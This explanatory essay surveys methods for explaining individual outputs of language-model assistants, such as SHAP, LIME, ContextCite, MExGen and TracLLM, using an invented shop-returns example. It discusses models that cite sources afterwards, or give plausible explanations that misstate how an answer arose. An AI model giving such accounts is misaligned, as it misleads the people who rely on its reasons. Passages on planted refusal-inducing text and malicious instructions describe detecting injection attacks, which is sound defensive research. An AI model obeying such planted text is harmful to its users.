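# Explaining individual outputs of language-model assistants: what attribution methods and transcripts can show

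## What counts as an explanation of one answer

To explain an individual output of an AI assistant is to say why it gave that answer to that question. An assistant here means the whole system that answers a user: its instructions, the conversation so far, any document search or other tools, and the language model or written rules that produce the reply. An explanation may be needed when a customer complains after acting on a wrong answer, or when an engineer wants to prevent the same mistake from happening again. Methods such as SHAP and LIME score the pieces of an input by how much each affected the output. Some assistants cite sources or state reasons when asked, and there is usually some record of the conversation. These provide different information, and a small example helps show which would be useful to whom.

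In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop's assistant, "I opened my headphones 20 days ago. Can I return them?" The assistant has three passages from the shop's help pages. Passage A allows returns within 30 days, passage B prohibits returns of opened audio products, and passage C gives delivery times. The assistant answers no.

The customer sees only the question and the answer, but software assembles one long text for the model. This text starts with system instructions the shop wrote, for example to be brief and keep to its policies. Any earlier messages in the conversation come next. A search component then compares the question with the help pages and copies the closest passages into the text. Here it copied all three, including passage C, which mentions days but isn't about returns.

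The model turns this text into a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one from that distribution. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write the probability of a whole reply as the product of these steps. With r₁, r₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply, and "context" for the text supplied along with the question:

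P(reply | context, question) = p(r₁ | context, question) × p(r₂ | context, question, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | context, question, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

So the reply is a random sample, and a second run on the same text may produce "Yes". "Passage B changed the answer" is then shorthand for a claim about probabilities. For example, with invented numbers, the assistant might answer "No" in 95 runs out of 100 with passage B and in 10 out of 100 without it. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so once the model has sampled "No", it computes the rest of the sentence, including any reason that follows, given that "No".

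### Three designs behind the same reply

A very different kind of system could have produced the same "no". In the textbook chapter *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, Jurafsky and Martin (2021) describe three ways to build a chatbot.

One way to build a chatbot is to write rules. In ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, Joseph Weizenbaum attached reply patterns to keywords and ranked the keywords. Given "I know everybody laughed at me", ELIZA used the rule for "everybody" because Weizenbaum had ranked that word 5 and "I" only 0. When no keyword matched, it gave a stock reply such as "PLEASE GO ON". A shop's chatbot might have a rule that sends a fixed refusal when a message contains both "opened" and "return".

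In another design, the program retrieves the stored reply that best fits the message and copies it out. In the third, a language model generates new text. It may work only from the question and what it learned in training, or it may also receive passages found by a search. The invented shop's assistant is of this last sort, called a retrieval-augmented assistant. The passages it retrieves are only material that the model may or may not use, whereas the text retrieved in the second design is itself the answer.

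Current products mix these designs. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, a tool for building business assistants, describes a language-model planner that chooses among tools, scripted topics and document searches. It advises builders to keep payments and deletions on fixed rules that run without any AI interpretation, and it describes a middle layer in which a person or a rule approves what the model does. In the older "classic" mode, trigger phrases select the topic, and document search can serve as a fallback when no topic matches. Two customers could therefore get the same sentence from the same assistant for very different reasons, because a rule produced one and a model produced the other.

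### What "why did it say that?" can mean

Back to the headphones. The customer asks why the assistant said no, and there are at least four things this might mean.

An explanation of one answer might mean an account of which inputs changed it. An engineer can test this by deleting pieces of the text and running the assistant again. On the invented numbers, passage B changed the answer. The word "opened" in the customer's message probably did too, since passage B doesn't apply to sealed headphones. Passage C presumably had no effect, and passage A, if it had any effect, made a yes more likely.

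A colleague in customer service may only care what supports the answer, meaning whether the shop's policy rules out this return. Nobody needs to run the model to check this. Passage B supports the answer, given that headphones are audio products. The word "opened" doesn't count as support, because it describes the customer's case and not what the shop allows.

The question may instead be which steps produced the answer. The explanation is then a sequence of events: the search ran, it returned three passages, the software added them to the text, and the model generated a certain number of tokens. These events are in the full log, which records everything the system received and did, including what never appeared on the customer's screen. The log would list passage C alongside passage B, but that doesn't show that passage C affected the answer.

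Finally, someone may be asking why people built or trained the assistant to behave this way. Perhaps the shop refuses opened headphones because it cannot resell them as new, or the model's developer trained it to prefer supplied documents over its stored knowledge. *Concept 1*, an introduction to the study of machine behavior from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, borrows a scheme from the biologist Niko Tinbergen that separates the mechanism that produces a behavior from the development that shaped it, the function it serves and the longer history behind it. The steps in the log are part of the mechanism. A customer who thinks the policy is unfair is asking about the other three, and a score for each word of the message would not answer that question.

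### Causes and supporting sources

Researchers use "attribution" both for finding what changed an answer and for finding what supports it, which causes much confusion. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave the two separate names. They use "contributive attribution" for finding the inputs that caused a statement, and "corroborative attribution" for finding sources that support it, whether or not those sources caused it.

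Their definition of the corroborative kind is a function that takes a source and a piece of the output and returns 1 if the source corroborates the output and 0 if it does not. Corroboration can require the output to repeat the source's exact words, to paraphrase it fairly, or only to follow logically from it. Passage B meets only the last standard, since a reader has to infer that "opened audio products" includes these headphones. The definition does not refer to the model, so passage B would support the same answer equally well if another model or a store clerk had given it.

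The contributive function does depend on the model. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for how important a source was to the model in producing that piece of output, compared with what would have happened without the source. In the main text of the paper, the sources are training documents, so the comparison is with a model trained without one of them. An appendix applies the same idea to a passage in the prompt, comparing the output with what the model would have produced without that passage. An engineer at the shop can use only this second version, because it requires rerunning the model but not retraining it.

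One still has to decide what counts as a different answer. Worledge and colleagues use the example of a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If removing a source changed the answer to "3,475,000 meters", the claim would be the same, so on their meaning-based version the source did not contribute. If the answer became "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source did contribute, because the claim changed. Measures that track only the probability of the original wording do not distinguish a change in meaning from a change in wording. In the shop example, "No, sorry" and "Unfortunately we can't take those back" should count as the same answer.

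Cause and support often coincide, as they do in the shop example. But suppose the model misread the 30 days in passage A as 13 and answered no because 20 days is too late. Passage A then caused the answer, while passage B supports it but played no part in producing it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give misreading as a case where the two kinds of attribution differ, because a search for support may find nothing while a search for causes should find the misread passage. If the model answered from stored knowledge, no passage caused the answer, even though passage B supports it.

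The text of an answer may not show how the model produced it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that supports the answer. The output looks the same whether the model used the document or answered from stored knowledge and added the citation afterwards. The paper calls a citation faithful only if the cited source both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

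### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

The term "faithful" comes from a wider debate about explanations of models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing. "The assistant said no because the shop doesn't take back opened audio products" is very plausible, but it is false in the version where the model misread passage A.

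Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. People's approval of an explanation measures its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion is not evidence of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

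An explanation's usefulness is not evidence that it is faithful. In one thought experiment, a tool claims to highlight the words that mattered to a model, but it highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and they would make better decisions, even though every highlight is a false claim about what mattered. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) therefore treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility as three separate qualities, each needing its own evaluation.

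Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible. An explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so it won't match the model's behavior on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, and that an explanation may be good enough for one task or one set of similar inputs without holding everywhere. For example, "It follows the opened-audio rule" could be a fair account of the headphones answer and its close variants but fail on a question about a laptop with built-in speakers.

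### Testing an explanation by changing the cause

If approval and usefulness do not settle whether an explanation is faithful, the most workable test comes from the interventionist account of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* traces to James Woodward. On this account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability distribution of E. Including probability makes the definition suitable for language models, whose replies are sampled. On this view, an explanation should show what would have happened if the cause had been different. For example, a man's taking birth control pills does not explain why he didn't get pregnant, because stopping them would change nothing.

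An explanation of causes should therefore predict what happens when someone changes the named cause. Saying that passage B caused the "no" implies a prediction about how the assistant would answer without passage B, and anyone who can run the assistant can test it. A SHAP or LIME score does not automatically imply such a prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these can be interpreted as causal only under further assumptions.

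Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, apply the test to real model behavior because the true causes are usually unknown, so explanations can't be checked against them directly. In one case, a model misstated the range of a small function, randomNum(max, min), and the proposed explanation was that the parameter names had misled it. If so, renaming them a and b should remove the error, and it very nearly did. Because replies vary from run to run, they compare rates over repeated runs. They count a claimed effect as real if the edit moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as absent if it moves it by 15 or less. By this standard, the drop from 95 to 10 in the invented shop example would easily count as real. Their explanations cover only the model's behavior, not the internal computation or training data behind it.

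Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add a baseline. An observer predicts the model's answer to a related question, first without the explanation and then with it, and the explanation gets credit only for the improvement. This matters in the shop example because most people would guess without the explanation that sealed headphones can be returned. The related question also has to stay close to the original. They cite an example from earlier work in which a model reasons that a hummingbird outweighs a pea, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict that answer, the observer must know what weight the model would give the bill, and the explanation contains nothing about that.

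An intervention in Woodward's sense affects the outcome only through the cause being tested. Deleting passage B also shortens the text and moves passage C next to passage A, and either change could affect the answer. Replacing passage B with a neutral sentence of similar length would come closer to such an intervention.

Backup causes are a harder problem. Philosophers discuss a bottle that Billy's rock shatters just before Suzy's rock arrives. Without Billy's throw, the bottle would still have broken. Similarly, the model might have learned that many shops refuse opened earphones, firmly enough to answer "no" without passage B. Deleting the passage would then change nothing, even if the model had relied on it in the original run. Rewriting passage B to allow the return could still reveal the dependence, if the answer became "yes". On Woodward's definition, one such change is enough to make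 the content of passage B a cause. An engineer who has only deleted the passage has not yet tested whether the answer depends on what it says.

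## How SHAP and LIME are applied to generated text

SHAP and LIME compute their scores by running a model many times on altered versions of one input, a more systematic version of the engineer's deletion of passage B. This kind of scoring is called feature attribution. Both methods are older than today's assistants and were designed for models that output a single number. They are also easiest to explain with such models.

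### Both methods on a classifier

Take a spam filter that reads an email and outputs the probability that it is spam. Deleting "free" may barely matter if "prize" is still there, and matter a lot if it isn't, so "free" has no single effect. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the units, meaning the pieces of input that receive scores. Start with no units, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when unit i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all orders:

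φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of units that does not contain i. Here n is the total number of units, |S| is the number of units in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the units in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n units in which exactly the units in S come before i.

The Shapley value is the only scoring rule that satisfies four properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output with all the units and the output with none (efficiency). Two units that have the same effect in every combination get the same score (symmetry). A unit that never changes the output, called a null player, gets 0. Finally, the scores for a sum of two outputs are the sums of the separate scores.

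Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this value. They use a slightly different list of properties, in which "local accuracy" is the counterpart of efficiency. "Missingness" means that anything absent from the original input scores 0. "Consistency" means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's score doesn't fall. They prove that only one set of additive scores has all three properties.

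SHAP also needs a definition of an "absent" feature. A word can simply be deleted from an email, but a credit model that takes income as an input needs some number for it. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average prediction given the features in S. That average is hard to compute, so practitioners usually fill in the missing values from other applicants, as if the features were independent. A SHAP score therefore measures a change from an average case, and using different comparison applicants would give different scores.

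Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took another route with LIME. It switches random units off, records the model's output for each altered input, and fits a surrogate model, a simple linear one that imitates the real model near this one input. The surrogate's weights are the scores. LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimizes

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g), with g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

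Each z is a list of ones and zeros showing which units are present, and f(z) is the real model's output on that version of the input. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original input grows, and σ sets how fast. Ω penalizes complicated surrogates, and for text it limits them to at most K words with non-zero weights.

In one test by Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right 94% of the time on held-out posts. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which belong to the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that if a model is far from linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful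 linear surrogate. One can get some warning of this by checking how well the surrogate predicts the model's outputs on the altered versions of the input.

KernelSHAP links the two methods. Lundberg and Lee noticed that SHAP and LIME produce the same kind of explanation, a baseline plus one number for each unit present. They then worked out which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values. The answer is to drop the complexity penalty and use

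π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where k is the number of units present and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. With ten units, a version that keeps only one unit gets a weight of 0.1, as does a version that drops only one, while a version that keeps five gets about 0.0014. LIME, by contrast, gives nearly empty versions very little weight because they are far from the original. The KernelSHAP weight is infinite when no units or all units are present, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly in those two cases. That is how the scores come to add up. LIME chooses its weights by rule of thumb, and its scores generally don't.

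### What has to change for generated text

An assistant's answer is text, often produced from a very long input. To apply SHAP or LIME, an analyst has to decide how to divide the input into units, how to remove a unit, and how to turn the answer into a number. Each decision affects what the scores mean.

The unit can be a word, a phrase, a sentence or a whole passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences in ContextCite, their adaptation of LIME. MExGen, which Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues present in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2025), can mix unit sizes within one explanation. It also lets the user exclude text from scoring, such as punctuation or the system instructions. In their question-answering tests, only the supplied text gets scores and the question stays fixed. ContextCite likewise varies only the context. In the invented shop example,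 neither setup would score the word "opened" in the customer's message, although it probably changed the answer. To get a score for it, the engineer would have to make it a unit.

Removing a unit usually means deleting it and joining the remaining text, which can change the meaning of what is left. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a context says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John, so the score for Charlie's sentence also includes the effect of that change. Another option is to replace the unit with a placeholder.

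To turn an answer into a number, one needs what Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a scalarizer. If the model's probabilities are available, the natural choice is the log-probability of the original answer. The model does not write anything new. The software feeds it the altered input followed by the original answer, and reads off how probable each token of that answer would have been. MExGen averages over the tokens so that long answers don't automatically score lower:

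S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the altered input and y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original answer. The same approach works for one sentence of an answer, but it can give a low score to a passage that the sentence depends on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The calculation for the second sentence keeps the first in place, so the model can derive the age from it. The passage that gave the birth year may then score close to 0 for the age.

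When only text is available, the model has to write a new answer for each altered input, and the scalarizer measures how similar the new answer is to the original. Embedding similarity compares vectors that represent the two answers. BERTScore matches individual tokens in one answer with similar tokens in the other. An entailment model estimates whether one answer follows from the other. These measures can give different results. "You can return them" and "You can't return them" share nearly all their words, so their embeddings might be similar, but an entailment model should find that neither follows from the other.

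Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how much the choice of scalarizer affects the ranking of units. On news summaries by DistilBART, a small summarization model, embedding similarity and BERTScore gave very similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.91. Log-probability agreed much less with the text-only scalarizers, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.58. Log-probability also did well under every scalarizer used for evaluation, so they recommend it where it is available. BERTScore came closest to it among the text-only scalarizers.

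### The shop example in numbers

Suppose the score is the probability of the original "no". With a new set of invented numbers, it depends on the passages like this:

| Passages supplied | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.2 |
| A only (returns within 30 days) | 0.1 |
| B only (no returns of opened audio products) | 0.7 |
| A and B | 0.9 |

Passage C, on delivery times, has no effect in any combination. Passage A on its own makes a refusal less likely, as expected, but when passage B is present, A makes a refusal more likely, perhaps because A's general rule makes it clearer that B is an exception.

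In half of all orders, A comes before B and changes the score from 0.2 to 0.1. In the other half, it comes after B and changes the score from 0.7 to 0.9. A's Shapley value is the average of −0.1 and 0.2, which is 0.05. For B, the two changes are 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.65. C's value is 0. The three values add up to 0.7, the difference between the score with every passage (0.9) and the score with none (0.2).

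The leave-one-out score, which is the drop when only one unit is removed, gives different values. Removing A lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, so A gets 0.2. Removing B lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1, so B gets 0.8. C again gets 0. These values add up to 1.0, which is more than the passages together changed the score.

The difference comes from the interaction between A and B. Separately, A changes the score by −0.1 and B by 0.5, for a total of 0.4, but together they change it by 0.7. The Shapley value splits the extra 0.3 equally between them, while leave-one-out includes the full 0.3 in both A's value and B's.

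An engineer deciding whether to delete passage B should use the leave-one-out score, which shows that the probability of "no" would fall by 0.8. The Shapley value of 0.65 would understate that drop. Shapley values are suited to dividing the assistant's shift toward "no" between the passages. Leave-one-out scores don't work well for that, because adding them up to predict the effect of deleting both passages would give "no" an impossible probability of −0.1.

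The choice of scalarizer can even change a score's sign. With the natural logarithm of the same probabilities, A's two changes become −0.69 and 0.25, and its Shapley value becomes −0.22. The assistant is the same, but a passage that slightly favored "no" now counts against it. This happens because halving a small probability, from 0.2 to 0.1, is a large change on a logarithmic scale. B's score is clearly positive with both scalarizers. I would not read much into the sign of a small score unless it stays the same under a different scalarizer.

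### ContextCite

ContextCite applies LIME's approach to the text supplied with a question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it as an algorithm:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Make a number of random ablations, versions of the context that each keep or drop every sentence with probability one half.
3. For each version, compute the probability p of the original answer and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)).
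4. Fit a linear surrogate to the results using lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly 0.
5. Use the remaining weights as the sentences' scores.

Step 3 converts the probability because a linear surrogate can predict values outside the range from 0 to 1. LIME gives more weight to versions close to the original, but ContextCite weights every ablation equally, so its surrogate has to predict the effect of removing half the context as well as the effect of removing one sentence.

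In the main example in the ContextCite paper, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 ablations are enough to fit a linear surrogate well. Two of the sentences matter, and the effect of removing both is close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear surrogate can describe it. A small number of ablations is enough because an answer usually depends on a handful of sentences. In theory, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

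Two measures are used to check the sentence scores. The top-k log-probability drop is how much the log-probability of the answer falls when the k highest-scoring sentences are removed from the context. A bigger drop means that the method found more influential sentences. The linear datamodeling score covers more cases by removing random sets of sentences. The effect of each removal is predicted by adding up the scores of the sentences that remain, and the measure is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities.

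Both measures can miss errors in the size of attribution scores. In the shop example, the Shapley and leave-one-out scores both put passage B first, so their top-1 drops are identical. They also rank the four combinations of A and B in the same order, so each has a linear datamodeling score of 0.8. But only the leave-one-out scores correctly predict the effect of deleting B. A high value on these measures is good evidence of which units matter, but weaker evidence of how much they matter.

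Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, text similarity, and scores taken from the models' gradients or attention weights. The attention-based scores came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially when there were few ablations. Its predictions were less accurate when the units were single words, possibly because an answer depends on many words at once and words depend more strongly on each other.

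ContextCite can point to a possible cause that researchers did not expect. In one test, researchers inserted text designed to cause a refusal into a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, and Phi-3-mini refused to summarize the article. ContextCite gave the highest score to a different sentence, about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused when the inserted text was absent, so the attack was not needed to cause the refusal. In most of the attack tests, the inserted text was responsible, and ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time.

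A linear surrogate can still fail, for example when several passages repeat the same information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few ablations and checking how well the surrogate predicts their results before trusting the scores. This check takes only a few extra runs and seems well worth doing.

### MExGen

MExGen begins with large units and divides only the important ones. It might score every sentence of an article, split the top few into phrases or words, and then score the mixture of whole sentences and smaller pieces. This gives users fine detail on the important parts without scoring every word.

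It can compute the scores with plain leave-one-out, C-LIME or L-SHAP. C-LIME is a version of LIME that uses about five or ten altered inputs per unit, instead of LIME's default of thousands in total, and removes no more than two or three units at once. L-SHAP approximates the Shapley value by trying combinations only among a unit's near neighbors. This avoids many runs, but it could miss an interaction between passages at opposite ends of a long context.

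For the automated evaluation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked units until 20% of the tokens were gone, and measured how quickly the output diverged from the original. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the standard software library's version of SHAP for long text, and gave PartitionSHAP at least as many model runs as MExGen.

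| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM news summaries, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| SQuAD questions, Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

MExGen did better in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, with the middle row as the exception. For practice, I think it is more useful to know how close leave-one-out comes to the more elaborate methods.

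 Most of the gain over PartitionSHAP seems to come from sensible units and from removing only a few at a time.

In the human evaluation, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company compared highlighted explanations of DistilBART's summaries. More of them preferred BERTScore (57%) than log-probability (35%) for explaining how the model produced the summary. They also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had performed about equally in the automated tests. Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer from the preference for BERTScore that explanations may sometimes be just as good with text-only access. That inference is weak, because ratings like these measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

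The last comparison is with the models' own rankings. The researchers numbered the units of an article, showed the model its own summary, and asked it to list the units that had mattered most. For Granite-3.3-8B on XSUM, with log-probability as the scalarizer, C-LIME scored 18.9 and the model's ranking scored 9.5. The gap shrank with a text-only scalarizer, to 15.4 against 12.4. The ranking from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, came close to C-LIME on CNN/Daily Mail, scoring 13.5 against 14.1.

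MExGen had an advantage in this comparison because it found the important units with the same scalarizer that the evaluation used to judge them. Both models are also well behind current ones. Still, a model's own ranking was never better than MExGen's in these tests, and ranking numbered units is easier to get right than assigning them numerical scores. Different tests are needed for the reasons an assistant gives in sentences.

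### The cost of many runs

Exact Shapley values for n units require the model's output for every combination of units, which means 2ⁿ runs. Three passages need 8 runs, 20 passages need about a million, and the 98 sentences in the Antarctica example would need about 3 × 10²⁹. Leave-one-out needs only n + 1 runs. LIME could explain a forest of 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 altered inputs in under three seconds on a laptop, but a single run of a large language model on a long context can take that long.

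The standard way to approximate Shapley values is to sample some orders at random. With e orders and n passages, this takes about e × n runs. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by searching through groups of passages. It divides the context into groups, scores each group as one unit, keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits those in half and repeats until each group holds a single passage. The number of runs grows with K × e × log n. For example, to find the top 5 of 200 passages using 10 random orders, sampling all the passages directly takes about 2,000 runs. The search takes six rounds with at most ten groups each, so it needs no more than about 600 runs.

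TracLLM also averages only the largest changes a group of passages makes, for example the top 20%. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model asked whether Alice is taller than Charlie. "Bob is taller than Charlie" is very informative once the model has "Alice is taller than Bob", but nearly useless before that, so averaging all the changes understates its importance. Using only the largest changes may help to find the right passages, but the resulting scores are no longer Shapley values and need not sum to any particular total.

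TracLLM was tested on its ability to find malicious instructions planted in long documents. On the MuSiQue dataset, 94% of the passages it picked out were malicious, against 72% for ContextCite and 68% for sampled Shapley values with similar amounts of computation. Leave-one-out scored 17%, because each instruction appeared five times and removing one copy changed little. A much simpler method, which gives the model each passage alone and measures the probability of the answer, did just as well as TracLLM and took 4 seconds per example instead of 404. It works when a single passage is enough to produce the answer, as in this test, but should fail when the answer depends on combining passages.

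*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the heavy computation in another way, by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbor predictor. For each token in the context, it stores a vector that represents the words before it. To explain a token in the answer, it looks for places in the context where similar words came before the same token. A known algorithm computes the predictor's exact Shapley values in time that grows with n or n² instead of 2ⁿ. These values may not hold for the language model, and the test results are mixed. On QuoteSum, where people had marked which passage each short answer came from, TokenShapley was right 92.5% of the time with Llama-3. On news summaries, removing the sentences it chose lowered the log-probability of the output by 1.01, compared with 1.38 for ContextCite's choices. The human labels are closer to a test of whether a passage supports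 the answer, while the drop in log-probability tests whether the removed text affected the output, so TokenShapley looks stronger at corroborative attribution than at contributive attribution.

In *TextGenSHAP*, Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2024) keep the real model and sample Shapley values faster. They adapt speculative decoding, in which software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks the guesses together, which is quicker than generating them one by one. They report that explanations for individual tokens take minutes instead of hours, and explanations for whole documents take seconds.

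*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method whose number of runs does not grow with the length of the context. It estimates leave-one-out scores rather than Shapley values. The method gives each unit a removal level from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully removed), and raises that level by reducing how much other tokens can attend to the unit. One backward pass through the model gives the slope of the output with respect to every unit's level at once. Because a slope describes only the effect of a small change, the method also estimates the curvature by changing all the levels in random directions and averaging the results. It then computes the few most uncertain scores directly.

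For an error of about ε, this takes on the order of √(log(1/ε)) / ε runs. At ε = 0.01 that is roughly 215, multiplied by an unknown constant, so the method can be worthwhile only for contexts with many units. Each run also takes more computation than an ordinary one because it computes higher derivatives. The guarantee assumes stability, meaning roughly that the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. Liaw and colleagues found shrinkage consistent with this in one experiment with Llama-3.2-1B and 12 short passages, which they call a proof of concept. They note that running every deletion directly may be faster with so few passages.

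### What access each method needs

| Method | What it gives | Runs of the model | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Effect of removing each unit from the full input | n + 1 | Text, or probabilities |
| Exact Shapley values | Division of the total change among the units | 2ⁿ | Text, or probabilities |
| ContextCite | Weights of a linear surrogate | 32 or more | Probabilities |
| MExGen with C-LIME | Weights of a local linear surrogate, in mixed units | About 5 to 10 per unit | Text, or probabilities |
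| TracLLM | The K most influential passages | Grows with K × e × log n | Text, or probabilities |
| TextGenSHAP | Sampled Shapley values | Many, but faster | Probabilities |
| TokenShapley | Exact Shapley values of a stand-in | None with units removed | Vectors for the text |
| Sketching | Estimated leave-one-out scores | Independent of n, if stable | Gradients and attention inside the model |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that many models available only through an online service return only text. This rules out the sketching method and, in their standard forms, ContextCite and TextGenSHAP. Some services report probabilities for the few most likely tokens at each step, but this may not be enough, because the original answer's tokens may no longer be among them once an important passage is removed. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has none of these problems.

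With text-only access, an investigator can use a scalarizer such as BERTScore, and TracLLM can use BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences. For a yes-or-no question, the investigator can also run each version repeatedly and count the yes answers. The invented shop example has three passages and therefore eight versions, so 100 replies to each would make 800 short replies, which is practical. The sampling error on each Shapley value would be about 0.03. That is small compared with passage B's 0.65, but it leaves some doubt about whether passage A's 0.05 differs from zero.

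## What attribution scores leave out

Running the model more often reduces the sampling error in an attribution score, but other problems remain even if the engineer knows exactly what text the model received. For example, the score depends on what replaces a removed passage, and a low score may only mean that the model had already learned the passage's content.

### Random replies

SHAP assumes that the same input always produces the same output. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) analyzes how the properties of the Shapley value change when a language model's replies are random. Efficiency, the property that the scores add up to the total change, no longer holds in general.

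The reason is easiest to see for passages A and B in the invented shop example, ignoring passage C. Their scores are

φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

φ(B) = ½ [v(B) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(A)]

When the two lines are added, v(A) and v(B) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so both cancel and leave v(A and B) − v(none), the total change. The cancellation can fail if each value comes from a single reply, counted as 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes", and the software requests a new reply every time it needs a value. Given only passage A, the model may answer "no" the first time and "yes" the second. The two values of v(A) then don't cancel, and the sum of the scores is 0.5 too high.

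Caching fixes the arithmetic because the software runs each combination once and reuses the stored result, so every value cancels exactly. It also saves a lot of computation, because the software would otherwise rerun each combination for every passage it scores.

However, the scores are then exact only for one set of draws. With the invented probabilities from the earlier shop table, there is about a 45% chance that the cached replies are "no" with B alone and with both passages, and "yes" otherwise. Passage B then scores 1 and passage A scores 0. There is also a 19% chance that the reply is "no" only when both passages are present, and then each scores 0.5. The scores add up exactly in both cases, but passage A's score depends on which replies were cached. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is.

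Averaging several replies for each combination reduces the noise, but it doesn't restore efficiency if the software draws a new average each time. The sensible approach is to average many replies and then cache the averages.

Randomness also affects the scores of passages that have no influence. Such a passage is guaranteed a score of 0 only if the measured values are the same with and without it in every combination of the other passages. When replies are sampled, those values vary by chance, so the irrelevant passage C will often get a small nonzero score.

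Sampling noise isn't a problem when the software can read the log-probability of the original answer, because it doesn't need to sample any replies. With text-only access, one needs a way to tell an effect from noise. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, propose comparing batches of replies. Their method samples a batch for the original prompt and measures how similar those replies are to one another. It then replaces one word with another of similar meaning, samples a second batch, and measures how similar its replies are to those in the first. If replies from different batches are about as similar as replies within the original batch, the replacement had no detectable effect.

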